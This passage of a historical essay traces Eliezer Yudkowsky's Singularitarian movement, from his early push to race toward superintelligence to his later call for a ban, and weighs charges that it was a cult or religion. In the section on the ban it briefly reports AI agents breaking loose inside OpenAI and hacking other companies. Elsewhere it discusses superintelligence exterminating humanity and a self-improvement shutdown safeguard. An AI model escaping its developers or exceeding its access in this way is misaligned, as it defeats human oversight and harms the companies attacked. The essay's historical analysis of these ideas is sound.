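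*My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky, 2008) attributes that confidence to his having worked out his own ethics by using his intelligence, which led him to assume that superintelligence would necessarily bring "supermorality". By 1997 he also had an argument, which he reconstructed from memory in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He reasoned that if life has no meaning, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility can be ignored when choosing, and that if life has a meaning, a superintelligence is the best way to find it. By this reasoning, anyone who objected that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity was saying either that this would be right or that nothing was right.

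Yudkowsky later realized he had been wrong to assume that any mind that worked out what it "should" do would necessarily do it. The same assumption makes the Shiva-Singularity, in which a superintelligent mind exterminates humanity, seem defensible, since a mind that always does right would do so only for a good reason.

The nanotechnology argument came later. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled a debate in 1997 or 1998 in which other technophiles insisted that defending against nanotechnology would be easy. He realised that nanotechnology could end all intelligent life, and concluded that he had to go "full steam ahead on AI" so that AI would arrive first. This was already his plan, "but now, with a different reason". (His dates may be slightly out, because his 1996 message already mentioned nanotechnology turning the Earth into "gray goo".) A reason found late can still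 be a good one, but it is suspicious when someone discovers that the world is in far more danger than he thought and doesn't change his plans at all.

Yudkowsky also changed his mind about Friendly AI. In a January 2001 list of positions he had changed, he said that making a superintelligence friendly might take additional effort, which he had previously denied. In the same list he moved his date for the Singularity seventeen years earlier, from 2025 to 2008.

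In his guide for newcomers, Worley described the new position as wanting to bring about the Singularity "as soon as possible and as safely as possible". He saw little conflict between speed and safety because he thought the same research brought the Singularity closer and made it safer. He expected the risk of disaster to fall within a few years as people worked out Friendly AI. The earliest forecasts he reported for a rapid takeoff ran from 2005 to 2010, and most Singularitarians agreed that if it had not happened by 2030, a catastrophe had probably prevented it. Worley's position works only if safety research keeps up with capability research, and he gave no reason to expect that it would.

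In *Creating Friendly AI*, published in June 2001, Yudkowsky proposed a limit on how far an AI could improve itself unchecked. The AI would count its improvements, stop and call for help after 50,000 that no programmer had checked, and shut down at 51,000. He called the simplest version "only a makeshift safeguard". Yet he also saw no good reason why a successfully Friendly AI should not "race at maximum speed to superintelligence", provided that only humans are corruptible by power. In the table of contents, he put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment.

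Yudkowsky changed course in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described looking back at his 1997 AI proposals and realising what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. He had argued carefully that full speed was wisest and had claimed to allow for the risk of a fundamental mistake, but he had never believed, emotionally, that such a mistake could happen. He now understood that even the best available project, with the best available arguments, could kill everyone, and that he had to say "I'm not ready". He found this hard partly because other AI researchers respected people who were ready to write code.

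Yudkowsky gave up the premise about conscience in two stages. By early 2001 he no longer assumed that a superintelligence would be good without special effort, but he still assumed that the effort would succeed. In late 2002 he gave up that assumption too. Racing to build a superintelligence before someone built a superweapon then stopped making sense, because a superintelligence that nobody knows how to make safe is itself a superweapon, and nobody gains by building it first. He kept the other premises. In 2008 he still granted that many lives were at stake and that nanoweapons might arrive first. He called these "righteous reasons", but answered that "Nature doesn't care".

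This is his own account, written six years later to teach a lesson, and his change of course was probably less complete than he made it sound. He had given up hurrying, but he still meant to build the AI, and in May 2004 the Institute was still telling SL4 that it wanted programmers for its development team.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in a comment on the 2008 essay that a group that insisted on solving Friendliness first would probably not finish first, so its work was unlikely to affect the future. Yudkowsky replied that researchers could not see what the problem required until they turned their backs on their "rivals and the ticking clock". That may be good advice for doing research, but it does not answer Legg's objection, because if a careful group stops and a careless one carries on, everybody still dies.

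### Nobody should build it

Legg's objection would not apply if everyone stopped, which is what Yudkowsky now wants. In their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, no matter who builds it or how good their intentions are. They call for an international ban, with monitoring of the advanced chips that such an AI would need.

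The policy closely resembles the enforcement half of Hibbard's 2003 draft. Yudkowsky still rejects the other half because, as his joke about the mannequins illustrates, he doesn't think a government can write down safe values for a superintelligence. He therefore wants governments to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence.

His tone has become more urgent again, this time in favour of stopping. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary by giving away a thousand electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". They pointed to AI agents that had broken loose inside OpenAI that May and were hacking other companies by July. *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares 2026), published a day earlier, called for immediate action.

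Yudkowsky and his co-authors also noted with satisfaction that Representative Brad Sherman had held up the book in Congress in January 2026. In 2003, during the old quarrel, Hibbard had cited SL4's discussion of testimony before Sherman's committee as evidence that people working towards the Singularity might resist regulation.

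## Was Singularitarianism a movement, a cult or a religion?

Yudkowsky saw the Singularitarians as people who happened to want the same thing. His principle of Independence meant that if every other Singularitarian "died in a tragic trucking accident", the last one would carry on alone.

Yudkowsky explained the idea with an example in which Alice has money, Bob has a plan and Carol has the skill to carry it out. Alice gives Bob a million dollars, and Bob hires Carol to write an AI. Most people would say that Alice is Bob's patron, that Bob should be grateful, and that Carol should do what Bob tells her. Yudkowsky dismissed this as a human habit that AIs working together would not share. In his view, nobody owes anybody gratitude or obedience, because Alice is using Bob to get a Singularity she wants anyway, and Carol is using Bob to spend more time writing AIs.

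This works only while the three agree. If Carol decides that Bob's design is dangerous, she can refuse to build it, but Bob still has the million dollars and can hire someone else. The pecking order that Yudkowsky wanted to abolish then returns, because it depends on who controls the money, not on how anybody feels about it. He admitted that it remained to be seen how well the idea would work. He also wrote that no person or institution had authority over Singularitarians except what they granted voluntarily, but that is a large exception, because the followers of most gurus also grant them authority voluntarily.

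### The name dispute of 2000

In September 2000, John Smart asked for a formal vote on whether the group should call itself "Singularitarians" or "Singularians". When Yudkowsky mentioned this to the Extropians, John Grigg suggested "Eliezerarians", with a winking face. Yudkowsky replied, "Wash out your mouth with soap, Grigg!" and added, "This is not a cult." He said people cared what he thought only because they were "walking in the same direction".

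The next day Natasha Vita-More, a transhumanist artist, asked whether the Singularity Institute meant to do research or to "exercise a belief system." She worried that a belief system would narrow what could become an enormous field of study. "Neither," Yudkowsky answered. "We're here to build the superintelligence." He wrote that the purpose of debate was to choose a course of action, not to show off how uncertain you were pretending to be. He considered it known that building superintelligence was significantly more promising than any other course.

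When Vita-More asked about belief, Yudkowsky declared that he was certain. He gave up that certainty in late 2002, which a thorough dogmatist would not have done.

People who called Singularitarianism a cult or a religion meant different things, and their complaints need separate answers. Some saw the Singularity as a new version of the Apocalypse, with heaven to follow. Others thought believers would wait passively for it, or that the group had a guru.

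### The Apocalypse, with computers

The religious comparison is older than the Principles. In *MORE ON THE FIGHT AGAINST ENTROPY!*, a message to the Extropians, Burkhead (1996) predicted that a new church would appear with the explicit aim of making the Apocalypse happen. He thought that whoever brought about the Singularity would know that the idea had its roots in the Bible.

At about the same time Anders Sandberg, another Extropian, complained of "singularity-worship" on the list. He wrote that many members treated the Singularity as "inevitable, easy and Destiny itself", although its inevitability had no better support than that of the dictatorship of the proletariat. Forste (1996), in *Singularity-worship*, agreed and joked about "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity". (Many American evangelicals expect God to take the faithful up to heaven in the Rapture.) Forste pointed out that nobody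 agreed on what the Singularity was, when it would come or whether it would be good.

Yudkowsky, who was seventeen, could see why his views looked like "religious ecstasy" to the others, but he said they came from experience and not from "the tradition of the Apocalypse". He knew he would never match Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and he had trouble even noticing everything in the book. He had also spent days on a program while taking Prozac, and later fixed and improved it in about fifteen minutes. He concluded from such experiences that nobody can imagine a greater mind, that greater minds make much faster progress, and that "there will be a Singularity".

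The last step does not follow, because his experiences suggest that cleverer minds are hard to predict but don't show that anyone will build one. Like a mystic, he also presented these experiences as private knowledge that his opponents lacked ("I've looked into the Beyond").

Yudkowsky had an even weaker case when he promised that superintelligences, or "Powers", would be good. He argued that any Power clever enough to threaten humanity would question its goals, search for the meaning of life and be bound by what it found. Hara Ra observed that if you replace "Powers" with "God", the thread "becomes theology". Damien Sullivan asked how Yudkowsky could know that the meaning of life would make a Power ethical without knowing what it was. The critics were right about this, and Yudkowsky eventually agreed.

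The argument resumed in December 2000, when Justin Corwin told the Extropians that the Singularity "already is a religious meme" because people expected it to solve every problem, even burnt toast. Samantha Atkins replied that technology and freedom had already improved life more than religious people had dreamed, yet nobody called them religions. She conceded that expecting utopia was going too far.

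The following July, a member signing as "Reason" asked whether there was any good reason not to found a religion on purpose, dedicated to immortality or to building a god, by which he meant a true AI. Atkins said she had thought about it many times. Tithes could pay for the research, she suggested, and an "Order of the Hallowed Byte" could treat free access to information as a sacrament, although the tax authorities were fussy about what counted as a religion. Reason urged her to write the "principia" and build a website. They were probably half joking, but since they discussed starting a religion because it would be useful, they presumably didn't think they already had one.

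Yudkowsky's formal answer to the religious comparison was Ultratechnology, the principle that the Singularity is a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event". He explained that doing something by chanting a spell is magic, while doing something really cool by pressing a button is ultratechnology. He also excluded anything that happens out of moral necessity or regardless of what people do. A new personal philosophy could not count as greater-than-human intelligence either, because having a brilliant idea doesn't involve technology.

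Yudkowsky did not exclude religious people. Someone who believed the Singularity would trigger Armageddon could still be a Singularitarian if she kept the two terms separate, preferably mentioned her belief no more than once, and kept it out of the engineering. If she really wanted Armageddon, she should call herself an "Armageddonist". He even wrote that he would use a magical ritual to create an AI if he were convinced he had found such a ritual.

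The principle of Ultratechnology counters Sandberg's complaint about Destiny, because an event that people have to bring about might not happen. It also separates Singularitarians from anyone who expects prayer to bring the event about. But it covers methods and vocabulary, while critics like Corwin were talking about hopes. A person can pursue eternal life for everyone by strictly natural means, and under the principle of Apotheosis, Singularitarians were meant to hope for it.

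### What scholars of religion found

Geraci (2010), a scholar of religion, makes the most detailed comparison. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* finds the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses in popular books about robotics. In the ancient apocalypses, God will soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer, establish a pure new kingdom and give people glorified bodies in which to live there forever. In the robotics books, evolution will soon free people from bodies that learn slowly, forget quickly and die, and they will live forever as software. They also describe a resurrection, in which computers simulate the dead.

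Geraci thinks the religious culture of the West produced these beliefs. He supports this by comparing the West with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist ideas give robots a place in sacred life and popular writers describe them differently.

His main evidence is four books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Kurzweil. Kurzweil does call his work a "spiritual quest" and has written of the need for a new religion, but these books are a poor guide to Yudkowsky's circle. Some of the pattern fits, including the nearness of the event, the end of suffering and the discontent with human limits. Max More, who wrote the Extropian Principles, said in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002) that he had always felt dissatisfied with human limits.

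Inevitability runs throughout the books Geraci studied, but it does not fit the Singularitarians on SL4. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a message to the list, Yudkowsky (2002) complained that Kurzweil believed in "the inevitability of his curves, not in activism". He called Kurzweil "a man with an idea" and the people on the list "people with a cause". This commitment to activism distances them from the prophecy Geraci describes, though having a cause does little to make a group look less like a sect.

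Other critics also wrote about broader subjects. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, attacked the "resplendent dogma" of the whole computer revolution. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* described the "creed of the singularitarians" as a belief that people will escape death by uploading their minds, which Yudkowsky never made a condition of membership. Two articles in the same issue of the journal *Zygon* discussed transhumanism as a whole. Cole-Turner's *The Singularity and the Rapture* compared transhumanist views of the future with those of popular evangelical writers such as Hal Lindsey, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson argued that transhumanism is a "secularist faith" that takes over religious themes and expects technology to provide salvation.

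The anthropologist Beth Singler studied a community closer to Yudkowsky, but one that came after SL4. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* examines an uproar on LessWrong in 2010 over a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Singler traces the idea to older religious arguments such as Pascal's wager, which holds that believing in God is prudent in case he exists. She calls the expectation of a Singularity with a will of its own "implicit religion", and notes the tension with the community's open contempt for religion. The episode is good evidence that some LessWrong readers were frightened in 2010, but much weaker evidence about SL4 in 2001.

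In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether he was religious. Yudkowsky said no, and added that humanity should just say "Oops" about religion. His denial doesn't answer Singler, who argues that people who reject religion can still reason in religious patterns.

A better reply is that a forecast can resemble a religious belief and still be true. Burkhead had pointed out in 1996 that Newton, Leibniz and Euler were all serious Christians. We judge their work by whether it holds up, whatever they hoped to find. Likewise, whether anyone can build a superintelligence depends on facts about minds and computers, not on what people hope.

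The resemblance still matters when we decide how far to trust the forecasters. People who badly want something to be true tend to check the evidence less carefully, and the Singularitarians badly wanted the Singularity. But this is a reason to check the evidence ourselves, since comparing their forecasts with the Book of Revelation doesn't show whether they are right.

### Sitting back and waiting

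A forecast can make people lazy even if it is true. In the 1996 thread, James Rogers called the Singularity "an excuse not to do anything" and thought people should act as though it would never happen. Another critic, whose identity is uncertain, warned that the idea could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky quoted this warning at the time without naming its source, in a reply that addressed "Lyle and More", presumably Burkhead and Max More. Eight months later he attributed it to Sandberg, but qualified the attribution with "I believe".

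Yudkowsky was offended, because he had just published a web page on how to enhance human intelligence. He wanted people to concentrate on practical problems such as AI and leave questions like how to revive frozen bodies until after the Singularity. Peter McCluskey also found the idea motivating. He argued that a more sudden change made it easier to imagine one person making the difference between a friendly future and a hostile one. Sandberg guessed that 95 per cent of people would react the other way, because so much responsibility would scare them.

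McCluskey then admitted that the Singularity made him more complacent about research into cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Leitl answered, "The harm's done, already." He said the Singularity might come late, and McCluskey would then need a decent freezing procedure that nobody had developed.

In *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, Yudkowsky (1997) conceded the point after talking with a professor who had read and liked his essay on the Singularity. The professor wondered whether to retire, since everything he did would soon be obsolete. He was working on more efficient chickens, so Yudkowsky asked whether feeding more people wouldn't help bring the Singularity about, and the professor decided not to retire. E. Shaun Russell advised Yudkowsky to begin by explaining how people could create the Singularity, because otherwise it might as well be a deity that people expected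 to save them on a certain date.

The principle of Activism later did much what Russell suggested. It excludes idle believers from membership, but it doesn't show how the idea affects everyone else who hears it. The evidence on that is limited to one professor, one admission about cryonics and Sandberg's guess. The problem among committed believers turned out to be haste.

### A guru and his followers?

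People usually call a group a cult when its members treat the leader as beyond criticism and suffer severe consequences for dissent. Yudkowsky sometimes talked like such a leader. In 1996 he told the Extropians that he might not be right, "but if I say you're wrong, you're almost certainly wrong", and someone called him "an arrogant bastard".

Yudkowsky defended the remark with Sturgeon's Law, the maxim that 90 per cent of everything is crap. He reasoned that this gave him a 10 per cent chance of being right and his opponent a 90 per cent chance of being wrong. He added that an argument fails if one link breaks, so finding a flaw is easier than being right. The point about broken links is fair, although a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The use of Sturgeon's Law is either a joke or a mistake, because the law also applies to Yudkowsky's opinions about who is wrong.

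The insult is useful evidence, since cult members don't usually talk to their leader like that. The Extropians disputed his plans for years, and he sometimes gave way in public, as he did over the professor. Dissent would have been harder on the restricted list, where he vetted the members. Messages from that list would be the best evidence for or against the charge, but they are also the hardest to get because they were semi-confidential.

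The Singularitarians could joke about being called a cult. In June 2001 the novelist Norman Spinrad, reviewing Damien Broderick's book *The Spike*, described Vinge as apparently "the central prophet of a little cult". Brian Atkins, the Institute's director, said they had better stay out of France, which had just passed an anti-cult law. "When do we get past the cult phase?" he asked. "100k members?"

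Yudkowsky was less relaxed about the cult label. In a 1996 line preserved by Michael Lorrey, he advised people to avoid the word "Extropian" because they were packaging the Singularity, "not the cult phenomenon". By January 2001 he insisted that Extropianism was perhaps an "ideology" but not a "cult", and that reporters who thought otherwise had not done their homework. "Ideology" seems about right for Singularitarianism too. It had a creed and a dominant founder, but in the surviving messages people argue with him far more than they obey him.

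### Saving people without asking them

Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism, wrote in *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy, Using Democracy to Ensure Technology Benefits* (2007) that futurist groups had plenty of "both gurus and followers". But he thought there was a worse problem than gurus, and he denied that a few bad members explained what was wrong with these groups.

His main objection was political. In *The Singularity Won't Save You*, Carrico (2007) argued that Singularitarians had two ways of dismissing worries about democracy. They could promise that the superintelligence would save everyone, or they could say that the danger was so urgent that a few experts had to decide for everyone, which would make the Singularitarians themselves the saviours. Yudkowsky had come close to the second argument in 2003, when Hibbard accused the Institute's side of contempt for democracy.

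Carrico was answering Michael Anissimov, who had argued that smarter beings would find better ways to run a sustainable civilisation, with fusion power and clean manufacturing. Carrico replied that people already had enough intelligence for this, that greedy, short-sighted politics stood in the way, and that "Robot Gods" would not help. He was right about problems that people know how to solve but don't. But there are many diseases that nobody knows how to cure, and more intelligence would help there.

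Neither of the earlier replies addresses his political charge. Engineers can correctly predict a natural event, bring it about, and still impose it on billions of people who never agreed to it. Independence makes this worse because it frees Singularitarians from obeying one another without requiring them to ask anyone else.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a broader attack in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these ideas drive the race to build artificial general intelligence and have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that AI developers use talk of safety and benefit to humanity to avoid accountability.

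The part of the genealogy that runs from the Extropians through the Singularitarians to LessWrong is solid. The link to eugenics is harder to apply to the Principles, in which Yudkowsky ruled out a Singularity for a chosen few. Tracing a belief's ancestry, like comparing it with Revelation, can't settle whether the belief is true or what its present holders want. The charge about accountability doesn't depend on ancestry and is stronger.

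Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) is about the futures that technology billionaires promise, such as superintelligence and colonies in space. Becker calls this an ideology of technological salvation, which treats every problem as technical and is profitable. Kurzweil is again easier to criticize than Yudkowsky. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), for example, quotes his claim that the 21st century will bring "more like 20,000 years of progress".

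The early Singularitarians do not appear to have profited much, since their Institute was appealing for money to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary. But Yudkowsky did treat every problem as a technical one. In 1996 he told the Extropians that there was no use discussing anything about a world with transhumans, because "they'll solve it in seconds".
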